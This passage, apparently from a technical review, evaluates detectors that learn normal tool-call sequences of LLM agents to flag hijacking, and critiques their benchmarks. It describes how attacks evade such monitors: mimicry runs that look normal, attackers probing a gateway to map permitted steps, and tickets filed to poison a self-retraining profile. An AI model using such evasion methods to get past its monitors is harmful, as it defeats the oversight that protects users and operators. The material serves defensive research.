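Two published detectors closely resemble the one the support agent's operator might build. Dang's gateway, Praetor, blocks calls before they take effect, while TraceAegis, by Liu and colleagues, assesses runs after they finish. Both learn the usual sequences from normal runs and also check what the calls contain. In their main tests, both caught more than 90% of attacks. But those tests were easier than real use in several respects, and neither detector was compared with a plain directly-follows automaton.

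### Praetor's results

Dang trained a profile on 400 normal traces from a customer-service agent with 15 tools, and used another 100 to measure how often Praetor disrupts ordinary work. Each state in the profile consists of a tool and up to three earlier ones. The same kind of profile for the support agent would therefore reject runs (b) and (c), but also the harmless run (a).

The attacks came from Agent Security Bench, a public collection of attacks on simulated agents. Dang tried five kinds of attack on five agents, with 1,000 attempts for each combination. Three agents had structured jobs (customer service, database administration and operating-system automation), and two had open-ended jobs (travel planner and research assistant). The table shows the percentage of attempts that achieved the attacker's aim, averaged over the three structured agents. Aegis is a scanner that checks each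 call against 22 known patterns and looks for unusual frequencies of events, but doesn't track the order of calls.

| Kind of attack | No defence | Aegis | Praetor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 86.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Indirect injection | 78.1 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Data theft in several steps | 89.5 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tool poisoning | 68.3 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Memory manipulation | 72.8 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
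| Average | 79.0 | 12.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Two thirds of the difference between Praetor and Aegis comes from multi-step data theft, where the order of calls matters most. The two did equally well against direct injection. Praetor also had the advantage of a profile made for the agent it was protecting. A plain list of the agent's permitted tools would have provided some of that advantage, and Dang's analysis of the blocked data thefts indicates roughly how much. The next table distinguishes between thefts that needed a tool missing from the profile and thefts that used a known tool in the wrong order. Its last column covers all five kinds of attack.

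| Agent | Blocked for an unknown tool | Blocked for wrong order | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 42% | 58% | 1.5% |
| Database administration | 28% | 72% | 1.9% |
| Operating-system automation | 15% | 85% | 3.2% |
| Travel planner | 12% | 88% | 8.6% |
| Research assistant | 8% | 92% | 12.6% |

A list of permitted tools would have stopped the attempts in the second column, but only a model of the order of tool calls could have stopped those in the third. More attacks got past Praetor on the agents where a tool list would have helped least. The results can't show why, because there were only five agents and they also differ in how varied their work is. With the research assistant, which has 64 tools, 18.2% of indirect injections succeeded. Dang concludes that Praetor suits agents with narrow, repetitive jobs, and the results support that.

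### How much history and how many traces Praetor needs

Dang also varied the number of earlier calls in each state. The third column below comes from a separate set of 200 attacks, each of which starts with three normal calls followed by a harmful one. Dashes mark values that Dang doesn't report.

| Earlier calls in each state | Average attack success | Success of the 200 order-based attacks | Normal tasks that failed |
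|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 100% | – |
| 2 | 8.5% | 45% | – |
| 3 | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 2.1% | – | 3.2% |
| 5 | 2.0% | – | 7.1% |

Praetor stopped none of the order-based attacks when each state held one earlier call, which means it compared each new call with the last two. A directly-follows automaton compares a new call with only the last one, so it would presumably have missed these attacks too. The directly-follows automaton is still a sensible first detector, but an operator worried about such attacks needs longer histories or written rules.

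The perfect score with three earlier calls is partly due to how Dang built the attacks. Each opens with exactly three normal calls, so three earlier calls cover everything before the harmful one. An attack with a longer opening might need a longer memory. The 100% in the first row is odd, because only 94% of these attacks succeeded with no defence. Dang may have counted every attack that Praetor let through, whether or not it succeeded.

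Increasing the training set from 500 traces to 5,000 cut failures of normal tasks to 0.2% and had little effect on security. Average attack success rose from 2.2% to 2.6%, as expected when more sequences are permitted. The larger set is therefore the better choice for an operator with clean traces.

### Problems with the Praetor test

The normal traces came from ToolBench, a collection of tool-use examples, whereas the attacks came from Agent Security Bench. The two benchmarks probably differ in their tools, the wording of their arguments and the order of routine steps. Praetor may therefore have blocked some attacks because of these differences, which would also have led it to block harmless runs from Agent Security Bench. Dang could have tested this by running harmless tasks from that benchmark through the profile. If Praetor had blocked most of those too, the low attack success rate would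 be little evidence that it can distinguish attacks from harmless behaviour.

The 2.0% failure rate for normal tasks is based on only 100 tasks, so its 95% interval is 0.2% to 7.0%. The false alarm rate could be higher, because an agent can often recover from a blocked call. Praetor blocked 12 calls in these runs, so it interfered with between 2 and 12 of the runs. A reviewer would have to deal with all 12 alarms. Dang gives no separate figure for the open-ended agents, which would probably have more false alarms and more successful attacks.

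Dang reports failure rates of 3.2%, 7.1% and 0.2%, which can't come from 100 tasks, but describes no larger test set. Dang also gives conflicting accounts of whether the customer-service profile contains a tool called read_db. The paper attributes 42% of the blocked thefts to tools missing from the profile and gives read_db as the example. But 3 of the profile's 142 permitted sequences end with read_db, and Dang lists it among the agent's valuable tools. If the profile does contain read_db, the split between thefts blocked for unknown tools and thefts blocked for wrong order is unreliable for this agent.

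Praetor's results come from a single-author preprint of April 2026, and its code and traces are due to be released only if the paper is accepted. Until other researchers can repeat the experiments, the safest conclusions are the broad ones that the order of actions matters for some attacks and that open-ended agents are harder to protect.

### How TraceAegis separates order from meaning

TraceAegis splits each run into units and checks those, rather than learning an automaton over individual calls. It first assigns each tool a level, starting with the tool's earliest position in any normal run, and then lowers levels where runs conflict until nothing changes. A unit contains one tool from each level the run reaches, and a new run passes the structural check if all its units have occurred before.

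For the support agent's 100 traces, the procedure puts *read* on the first level, *lookup* and *summarise* on the second, and *email* and *close* on the third. *Email* and *close* share a level only because two runs closed the ticket without an email. A run with a lookup, a summary, an email and a close splits into four units: read-lookup-email, read-lookup-close, read-summarise-email and read-summarise-close.

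Checking these units gives results that none of the automata in this example gave without a hand-set limit or guard. The structural check accepts the harmless run (a) and flags (b), because read-email is a new unit. But it accepts (c), because extra lookups produce no new units, and (d), because its tool names are normal. It would also accept an email sent after the agent had closed the ticket, since it ignores order within a level. Splitting runs this way avoids false alarms from arbitrary changes in order, but misses changes in order within a level that matter.

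If a run passes, a language model then compares it with rules learned from the normal runs, such as which symptoms lead to which hospital department. This second check can catch a run like (d) if the rules cover the relevant argument.

### TraceAegis's results

Liu and colleagues tested two simulated agents, one that directs patients to clinic departments and one that handles purchase requests. Half of the 300 abnormal runs for each agent had a new and malicious sequence of calls. The other half had a familiar sequence with a wrong connection, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

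TraceAegis did best overall with the language model DeepSeek-V3. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.965 for the clinic agent and 0.932 for the purchasing agent. (The paper's introduction swaps these two scores.) DeepSeek-V3 without TraceAegis scored 0.850 for the clinic and 0.842 for purchasing. The precision and accuracy figures are consistent with a test of 300 normal runs per agent, of which TraceAegis wrongly flagged 10 for the clinic (3.3%) and 21 for purchasing (7%).

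Half the runs in such a test are abnormal, and 97% of the clinic detector's alarms are real. If only 2% of runs were abnormal, its detection and false alarm rates would stay the same, but only 37% of its alarms would be real.

| Abnormal runs detected | Clinic | Purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| New, malicious sequence | 141 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| Familiar sequence, wrong connection | 148 of 150 | 130 of 150 |

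How well TraceAegis works depends heavily on the language model it uses. With Gemma 3, a much smaller model, it detected only 64 of the 150 wrong connections in purchasing.

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which were useful. Without the levels, the clinic score fell from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3, and from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B. The last score is lower than the 0.667 that flagging every run would give on a balanced test. Without the levels, runs that involved several departments produced muddled rules, including one that mixed visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology.

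Removing the learned rules had a smaller effect, lowering the scores to 0.908 and 0.892. The structural check alone can't explain these scores. Half of the abnormal runs followed familiar sequences, and a purely structural check should have missed nearly all of those. The version without rules still detected 92% of all abnormal runs, so a language model must have judged the meaning of the runs in some other way. Liu and colleagues give no score for the structural check alone, which would be the most useful figure for somebody planning to use only an automaton.

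Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. The company's testers created 140 abnormal runs by changing the order of the agent's steps or replacing a link to code with a script. TraceAegis detected 132 of them, or 94%, with a 95% interval of roughly 89% to 97%. This is the most realistic of the tests because it used a real agent and workflow. But Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the company's normal runs TraceAegis flagged, so we can't tell whether it would raise too many false alarms for practical use.

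### Detectors that need more than normal runs

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) describes a system with a similar aim that needs different information. It is a neural network trained on 5,752 normal runs, each paired with the user's request. It learns to reconstruct normal sequences of steps and to match them with the right request. Training needs no examples of bad runs, but Advani set the alarm threshold using anomalies that GPT-5 made by inserting one to three wrong steps into normal runs. On further anomalies of this kind, the F1 score was 0.88 for one dataset and 0.94 for the other. The precision figures imply false alarms on roughly 9% and 4% of normal runs.

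Advani also trained the network on each of its two tasks alone. The network scored 0.75 when trained only on reconstruction, which is the task closest to what an automaton does. It scored 0.82 when trained only to match runs with requests, and 0.92 when trained on both tasks. The support agent's operator could also compare runs with requests, for example by flagging a run with no email when the customer had asked for a written answer.

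Trajectory Guard also detected 86% of the attacks in RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of a set of failures in multi-agent systems. Neither set contained normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything unfamiliar would have scored 100% on both. These results therefore don't show that Trajectory Guard can tell good runs from bad ones in those settings.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), previously called Pro2Guard, predicts danger instead of detecting unusual behaviour. Experts choose conditions that can be true or false, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and define which combinations are unsafe. The system learns the probabilities of moving between these combinations from recorded runs, and raises an alarm when the estimated probability of staying safe becomes too low. In tests with simulated household agents, asking the agent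 to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of task completion. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but left more tasks unfinished. Because experts define the dangers in advance, ProbGuard can flag a harmful habit even if it occurs in every training run, but it can't warn about dangers they didn't define.

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that represents agents and tools as a graph and uses a language model to check their interactions against written security policies. It depends on people writing good policies. The paper demonstrates successful detection of a handful of attacks in an email assistant and in Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose multi-agent system, but does not measure detection or false alarm rates.

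*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) trains classifiers on labelled attacks, and *TrajAD* does the same with synthetic anomalies. Zavrak's comparison of earlier work lists TraceAegis as supervised, although TraceAegis learns its profile from normal runs, and Trajectory Guard as a set of lightweight rules, although it is a neural network. One therefore has to read the original papers to find out what labels a system needs.

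| Detector | What it needs apart from normal runs | False alarms in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Praetor | A list of sensitive arguments | 2 of 100 tasks failed; up to 12 runs affected |
| TraceAegis | A language model | About 3% and 7% |
| Trajectory Guard | User requests, and anomalies for the threshold | About 9% and 4% |
| ProbGuard | Conditions and unsafe states chosen by experts | None at one setting in simulated driving |
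| SentinelAgent | Security policies and a language model | Not measured |

### Harmful runs inside the learned language

Run (d) is the simplest example of a harmful run that no model of tool names can distinguish from normal ones. If the arguments of such a run also satisfy every guard, the profile can't detect it. More training traces don't help, since they only confirm that the sequence is normal. Because the automaton generalises, it can also accept a harmful run that combines normal steps in a new way. Merging more states reduces false alarms but makes the automaton accept more of these combinations.

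This problem is older than AI agents. In 2002, David Wagner and Paolo Soto showed that attackers could disguise attacks on Unix programs as normal sequences of system calls. They called these mimicry attacks.

Dang measured how often an attack might match a permitted sequence of calls in Praetor. The customer-service profile permits 142 sequences, compared with about 759,000 possible sequences of five calls. Of 1,000 data thefts added after normal opening calls, 14 matched a permitted sequence. The guards on arguments then stopped all 14, but with so few cases, the true share of such thefts that get past the guards could be as high as 23%.

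The 98.6% failure rate may not hold for a determined attacker, who can look for the few sequences that work, because Dang generated these attacks by a fixed procedure. In another experiment, a simulated attacker could submit 100 test calls for each target and observe whether Praetor allowed them. The attacker found 88% of the permitted next steps, including those that led to the most valuable tools, but achieved a harmful result in only 1.2% of cases because the calls' arguments also had to pass the guards. Checking the order of calls limits what an attacker can do, but the guards have to stop most of the remaining attacks. When Dang switched off the guards on text, the success rate of tool poisoning rose from 3.0% to 18.5%.

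The email assistant from He and colleagues has the same weakness as the support agent. One of the attacks follows the same path as a legitimate automatic reply, and only the content and recipient of the reply reveal it. In Zavrak's tests on RAS-Eval, classifiers that used only tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments reached an AUROC of about 0.64. With the text of arguments and responses, the AUROC was 0.89. Most attacks in that benchmark change the content of calls but not their order, so a model of call order has little to detect.

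*Agent-Sentry* (2026) addresses the problem by recording where each argument came from. It distinguishes values in the user's request from values the agent read in a trusted or untrusted source, and blocks calls that don't fit known legitimate patterns. Run (d) would look different from a normal run because the recipient's address came from the text of a ticket instead of the customer's account. The approach depends on recording these origins correctly, which is harder than recording tool names.

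Written rules can help with harm that builds up over several calls. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) covers monitors that check a whole run against rules about order and time. One of its two benchmarks, STAC, consists of attacks made up of calls that each look ordinary on their own. The benchmark's creators report success rates above 90% for these attacks. A rule such as "never send an email containing one customer's data to another customer" doesn't depend on what was common in training, so a harmful run can't satisfy it by looking normal.

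### Test runs that resemble real ones

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors, including those of Praetor and TraceAegis. Where test sets mixed good and bad runs, between 16% and 86% of the runs were attacks or anomalies. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only Dang's included attackers who adapted to the detector. Abbasi and colleagues then trained their own detectors with labelled attacks. Their results show that a convenient test can be misleading, but they don't show how well Praetor or TraceAegis would do.

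The same tasks often appear in both training and test data. Because different tasks need different tools, a detector can then learn to recognise the task instead of the attack. Zavrak measured the effect by splitting the runs into training and test data in two ways, first at random and then so that no task appeared in both. A detector that didn't use the text of calls had an AUROC of 0.898 with the random split and 0.640 with separate tasks. With the text, the AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.891.

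For a detector that learns only from normal runs, repeated tasks mainly make the false alarm rate look too low. If the support agent handles the same billing question hundreds of times, a random split puts copies of it in both sets. The operator should also split by time, for example by training on runs up to June and testing on July. The test then includes whatever changed in July, as real use would. (When Dang replaced a fifth of an agent's tools without updating the profile, normal tasks failed far more often.)

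The normal and malicious runs should come from the same agent, language model and kinds of tasks, but often they don't. In the RAS-Eval data that Zavrak used, the normal runs came from eight language models but all the attacks targeted one, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising the model. In the data that Abbasi and colleagues took from AgentDojo, another public benchmark, one model accounted for 81% of the successful attacks. The length of a run can also hint at whether it is normal. For TraceAegis's clinic agent, normal runs averaged 4.7 calls, malicious sequences 3.4 and wrong connections 6.6.

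Such clues can give a detector a high score on one benchmark that it can't repeat on another. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors reached an AUROC of 0.996 when they trained and tested it on AgentDojo, but did no better than chance on AgentDojo when they trained it on another benchmark, AgentDrift. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a language-model monitor that compares the agent's actions with the user's request and wasn't trained on either benchmark. It reached 0.930 on AgentDojo, but if 2% of runs contained attacks, only about one in ten of its alarms would be real.

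### Rare harmless runs and failed attacks

Any detector looks good when the normal runs in its test set are all typical. If the operator tested the support agent's detector only on the three most common sequences, the test would leave out the two runs without an email and most of the false alarms. AgentDrift deliberately includes harmless runs that resemble attacks. For one detector with an AUROC of 0.879, a fixed threshold and attacks in 2% of runs, precision varied between 3.9% and 11.7% depending on what share of the harmless runs resembled attacks.

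The operator therefore needs to deliberately collect unusual harmless runs, such as those involving tickets that need no reply, customers with several accounts or temporary database failures. The operator should report the results for these runs separately and also weight them by how often such runs occur in ordinary use, since a test with 30% strange tickets would exaggerate the rate of false alarms.

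Failed attacks also need their own category. If an agent reads an injected instruction and ignores it, its actions are normal and a detector of abnormal behaviour should not flag them. The AgentDojo data of Abbasi and colleagues contain 4,987 failed attacks and 2,294 successful ones. Counting the failed ones as attacks would make a good detector appear to miss most attacks, while counting them as ordinary normal runs would hide how it behaves when an injection is present.

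### How many runs a test needs

Small tests can't support precise claims. No multi-step data theft succeeded in Praetor's 3,000 attempts on structured agents, which would put the true rate below about 0.12% if the attempts were independent. But automated tests often produce many variants of a few attacks. If the 3,000 attempts came from only 30 templates and all variants of a template had the same outcome, the upper limit would rise to about 12%. Researchers should therefore report how many distinct attacks they used and calculate confidence intervals from those.

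Comparing false alarm rates takes more runs than most of these tests have. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% rate from a 4% rate, an operator needs about 1,100 independent normal runs for each detector. Testing both detectors on the same runs usually reduces the number needed, because the operator can focus on the runs where they disagree.

For the support agent, a reasonable test could start with 300 tickets from after the training period. The operator copies each ticket, adds an injected instruction to the copy and runs the same agent on both versions in an isolated environment. A reviewer then checks which injections succeeded before seeing the detector's results. The operator fixes the threshold in advance and reports the share of runs flagged separately for clean runs, successful attacks and failed attacks.

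The operator should run the same tickets through a list of permitted tools, a directly-follows automaton and the full detector with its guards. If the tool list catches nearly as many attacks as the full detector, the operator can save a lot of work by using it alone. If only the guards catch the remaining attacks, improving the guards will be more useful than enlarging the automaton.

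## Keeping the model current and handling its alarms

Even a profile that did well in testing describes the agent only as it was when the operator recorded the training runs. New tools, instructions, language models and customers change what is normal, and the detector may then flag legitimate work until somebody updates the profile. Updating the profile and reviewing alarms both take people's time, and a careless update can make the detector accept an attack.

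### How changes show up in the alarms

The pattern of new alarms often indicates their cause. For the support agent, it might look like this:

| Change | Example | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The agent can now translate tickets | Every run with a translation stops at the same unknown call, from the day of the release |
| New instructions | "Confirm receipt by email before doing anything else" | Known tools in a new order, in almost every run |
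| New language model | The operator switches to another provider | Few unknown steps, but different surprise scores and perhaps text that the guards reject |
| New customers | More businesses with several accounts | A slow rise in alarms, mostly for long series of lookups |

Some changes cause no alarms. If new instructions require the agent to look up every customer, the share of runs with a lookup rises from 38% to 100%, but a run with one lookup has an average surprise of 0.36 bits, far below the threshold of 1.51. The profile is now out of date, because a run that skips the lookup has become unusual but still gets the lowest score. The operator can detect such changes by comparing counts from week to week. Between two weeks with 1,000 runs each, chance alone would rarely move the share of runs with a lookup by more than about four percentage points.

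Operators usually know in advance about new tools and instructions, so they can record test runs and update the profile before release. New kinds of customers arrive without notice, and a provider may update a model without changing its name.

### The cost of replacing tools

Dang simulated a tool change by replacing a random 20% of an agent's tools without updating the profile. Praetor then made 24.0% of normal tasks fail, up from 2.0% before the change. After one update with 350 human-approved sequences, the failure rate fell to 3.8%. Dang estimates the work at 8.75 analyst-hours, or a minute and a half per sequence.

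These figures are only a rough guide. Dang doesn't give the number of test tasks, so the remaining gap between 3.8% and 2.0% could be due to chance. Dang also doesn't report how many attacks succeeded after the update. The result must also depend on which tools changed. For the support agent, replacing one tool out of five is also a 20% change, but it affects 38% of runs if that tool is *lookup* and all of them if it is *read*.

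Reviewers may also need more than a minute and a half to decide whether a sequence is safe. At five minutes each, reviewing the 350 sequences would take about 29 hours. Leaving the profile out of date would still be worse, because at 10,000 runs a day, a 24% failure rate means 2,400 failed tasks every day until the update.

If a new tool does the same job as an old one, mapping both names to the same symbol keeps the old transitions valid, so the operator may not need to relearn the order of calls. The guards still need checking because the new tool may take different arguments.

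### Whether a new language model needs a new automaton

Changing an agent's language model may affect the order of its actions less than one might expect. Cho and colleagues used traces from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) had attempted the same tasks with the same tools. For each company, they learned one automaton from all four models' traces, and the share of steps it could follow rounded to 1.000 for every model. They conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape an agent's sequences of actions more than the model does.

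However, an automaton learned from runs of all four models already reflects the habits of each. For an operator who changes models, the more useful result is the earlier one, that automata learned from one model's runs could follow 96% to 99% of the steps in another's. The lowest figure, 96.2%, was for the airline. If the unknown steps there were spread evenly, 54% of 20-step runs would contain at least one, and a gateway that blocks every unknown step would disrupt those runs.

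The automata are also fairly permissive, so another model's runs can fit them easily. All four models had the same tools and prompts, so the experiment didn't test the effect of changing tools. Dang's experiment changed the tools but not the model, and it measured failed tasks instead of steps, so the two results are not directly comparable. Together they still make it plausible that new tools disrupt a profile more than a new model does.

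Scores transfer from one model to another less well than transitions do. Cho and colleagues trained classifiers to predict failure from one model's runs and tested them on other models' runs. The average AUROC was 0.877 on the same model and 0.786 on a different one. For the worst pair it was 0.54, barely above chance. They did not test guards on arguments, which a model with a different writing style could easily violate.

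Cho and colleagues, several of whom work at Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, limit the claim to these three sets of tasks. The four models date from 2025, and newer ones may solve the tasks differently. After a change of model, the detector should only raise alerts, and not block calls, until the operator has enough new runs to recalibrate the scores and check the guards.

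### Updating the profile

When a reviewer approves a blocked call, Dang's update procedure puts it in a queue, and the profiler adds the queued calls to the profile overnight. A more complete version for the support agent would have six steps.

1. The gateway saves the blocked call with the run so far and the task.
2. A reviewer decides whether the agent should be able to take this step whatever the ticket contains.
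3. If so, the operator repeats the task in a test environment without blocking, to record the rest of the run.
4. The operator adds the approved run and any new guards to the training data, then rebuilds the profile.
5. The operator replays old normal runs and known attacks through the new profile.
6. The new profile runs alongside the old one for a day or so without blocking anything, and somebody examines the runs on which they disagree.

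The third step is necessary because when the gateway blocks a call, the log can't show what the agent would have done next. Suppose the support agent gets its translation tool and the normal run becomes read, translate, summarise, email, close. The gateway blocks the translation, so the log has no example of a summary after a translation. If the reviewer approves only the blocked call, the gateway will block the summary the next day. A directly-follows automaton would need two rounds of blocking and approval. Praetor would need four, because its states include up to three earlier calls, so every later state in this run contains the unfamiliar translation. Approved steps must also be exempt from pruning, or the rebuild might delete a step that occurs only once.

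Rebuilding the whole profile is usually simpler than changing parts of it. Dang's profiler takes about 12 seconds for 500 traces. The operator should keep the old version so that a bad update is easy to reverse.

The fifth step can reveal consequences that the reviewer missed. Suppose the operator wants the agent to confirm receipt by email and therefore permits an email directly after a read. The directly-follows automaton then accepts exactly one more complete run (read, email, close), which is the sequence of the attack in run (b). To continue working after the confirmation, the agent also needs a transition from email to summarise. Summaries and emails can then alternate, so the automaton accepts any number of emails in one run. Replaying run (b) would expose the first problem, and the guard on confirmations described earlier would solve it. Solving the second requires a limit on the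 number of emails.

Replaying old normal runs checks whether an update did more than add transitions, because adding a transition can't make an automaton reject a run it used to accept. If the new profile rejects an old run, the likely cause is a mistake in the encoding or pruning, or a guard that somebody made stricter.

Dang's procedure only adds behaviour, so the profile grows with every update. When the operator withdraws an instruction, the transitions it required should also be removed. Deleting every step that has not occurred for three months would be risky for a small deployment. With 100 runs a week, a legitimate step that occurs in one run in 1,000 has a 27% chance of not appearing in 13 weeks. Reviewing steps that have been absent that long is safer than deleting them.

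### Why the profile should not retrain itself

Automatic retraining would avoid most of this work, but it would also let outsiders change the profile. Suppose a detector only raises alarms, and the software relearns the automaton every night from all recent runs, dropping steps seen fewer than three times. On Monday, an attacker files three tickets that make the agent send an email straight after reading. The detector flags all three runs, but they stay in the log, so on Tuesday the automaton accepts the sequence.

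A gateway that blocks unknown calls and retrains only on the calls it allowed would not learn that transition. It also couldn't learn any legitimate new transition, so retraining would not solve the problem of new tools. Its numeric guards could still widen a little every night, as in the earlier example of slow poisoning.

Human approval prevents this kind of silent change, though a reviewer can make mistakes. An attacker could file many harmless tickets that trigger the same alarm, hoping a tired reviewer will approve the new step. The reviewer can resist this by asking for the business reason for the step, because many similar tickets don't justify it on their own.

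### What a reviewer needs from an alarm

An alarm that gives only a score of 1.73 bits doesn't help anyone decide whether run (b) is an attack. An automaton can supply much of the missing information because it records where the run departed from normal behaviour.

| Information | Run (b) |
|---|---|
| State | The agent has just read the ticket |
| Refused transition | From read to email |
| Usual alternatives | Summarise in 62 of 100 cases, lookup in 38 |
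| Arguments | The recipient is not the customer who opened the ticket |
| Task given | Answer a question about a bill |

Dang's log entry for a blocked call contains the session, the state, the tool, the arguments and the time. The software can look up the usual alternatives in the profile, but it has to fetch the task from the agent's records. Whether the behaviour is reasonable often depends on the task. In run (c), for example, 40 lookups might be reasonable if a company with 40 accounts has asked for a full statement. An alarm for such a run should also show the whole series of lookups, because no single lookup is unusual.

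Many organisations do not have these records readily available. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that Salt Security, which sells products for monitoring agents, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals. Only 12.5% of respondents said they could consistently trace an agent's complete path from instruction to outcome. More than six in ten thought they would need hours or days to reconstruct what an agent had done the day before. Dang's estimate of a minute and a half per sequence is realistic only if the record is already complete.

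Dang suggests having a second language model group the blocked calls and summarise them for the analyst. Grouping by refused transition works well after a new release, when hundreds of alarms have the same cause. But such a group can include an attack, so the reviewer should also check it for runs with unusual arguments. The second model needs protection too, because the ticket text it reads may contain the attacker's instructions.

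### How many alarms are real

In October 2026, the data company Snowflake published a review of 610 sessions that a detector had flagged in its own internal data.

| Reviewers' verdict | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |

Only one alarm in 29 was a confirmed detection. Even if all 28 undecided cases were real, the share would be 8%. At five minutes per session, the review would have taken about 51 hours, or nearly two and a half hours for each confirmed detection.

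The review of Snowflake's detector doesn't show how many false alarms a learned automaton would raise. Snowflake used a different kind of detector, which selected suspicious sessions for a separate stage to judge and mainly targeted people who misuse agents for cyberattacks. Snowflake also warns against treating the figures as production accuracy. It doesn't give the total number of sessions, so readers can't calculate a false alarm rate. The review also covered only flagged sessions, so it can't show what the detector missed.

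Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks. Snowflake found that neither the agent's technique nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context. An automaton would have the same difficulty with an agent that does such work, though probably less with a support agent whose normal runs look nothing like an attack.

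Two of Snowflake's practices would suit any detector. Reviewers must give a reason for every verdict, and nobody can overwrite it later. Also, when the system fails to analyse a session, it reports an error instead of counting the session as harmless. Snowflake has a commercial interest, since it plans to build the detector into its product Cortex AI Gateway.

### What companies sell and what security teams report

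In September 2026, Google offered its Agent Anomaly Detection service in private preview. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, the first layer uses statistics and small machine-learning models to find unusual sessions. A second layer examines these sessions and produces a verdict with an explanation, and a third can analyse individual tool calls.

Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives an example that closely resembles run (c). A user asks an agent for 100 items of stock at a time until the agent has listed the entire catalogue. The first layer detects the large number of repeated calls. A language model in the second layer reads the exchange and classifies it as systematic copying. The alarm includes an explanation of the finding and several recommendations, one of which is to limit how often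 the user can call the tool.

This arrangement uses the expensive language model on only a small share of sessions, but the second layer never examines a session that the first layer classifies as normal. Run (d), in which an ordinary-looking email goes to an attacker, might never reach the second layer. The analysis takes place outside the live run, so it doesn't delay the agent. An application can use the findings to block later calls, but it can't recall an email that has already been sent.

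In its documentation, Google gives no detection or false alarm rates and doesn't say whether the first layer learns the order of calls. Google also has an interest in selling the rest of its platform. The service works only for agents built with Google's development kit and run on its cloud, and it sends its findings to Google's security product.

The security vendor Abnormal AI surveyed 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees for its 2026 report on behavioural security. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports that nearly half said their organisations were "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining a baseline of normal agent behaviour, while about two in five said theirs were very or extremely effective. Just over half said that a behavioural anomaly of any kind typically took at least four hours to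 deal with, from detection to repair.

Only about half of the organisations maintained baselines for agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins. Many of those who reported no success may never have tried, which would make the survey weak evidence that normal agent behaviour is hard to define. The answers are also self-assessments, and nobody tested the respondents' detectors. Abnormal AI benefits from the impression that teams need help, because it has announced a product that monitors agents for unexpected behaviour (Help Net Security, *Abnormal AI brings governance, cloud security, and threat investigation into one suite*, 2026).

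Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that organisations struggle to define normal behaviour partly because they don't have a good overview of the agents they run. She recommends listing all agents and giving each an owner who decides what is normal for it. That owner would also be the obvious person to approve changes to a learned profile.
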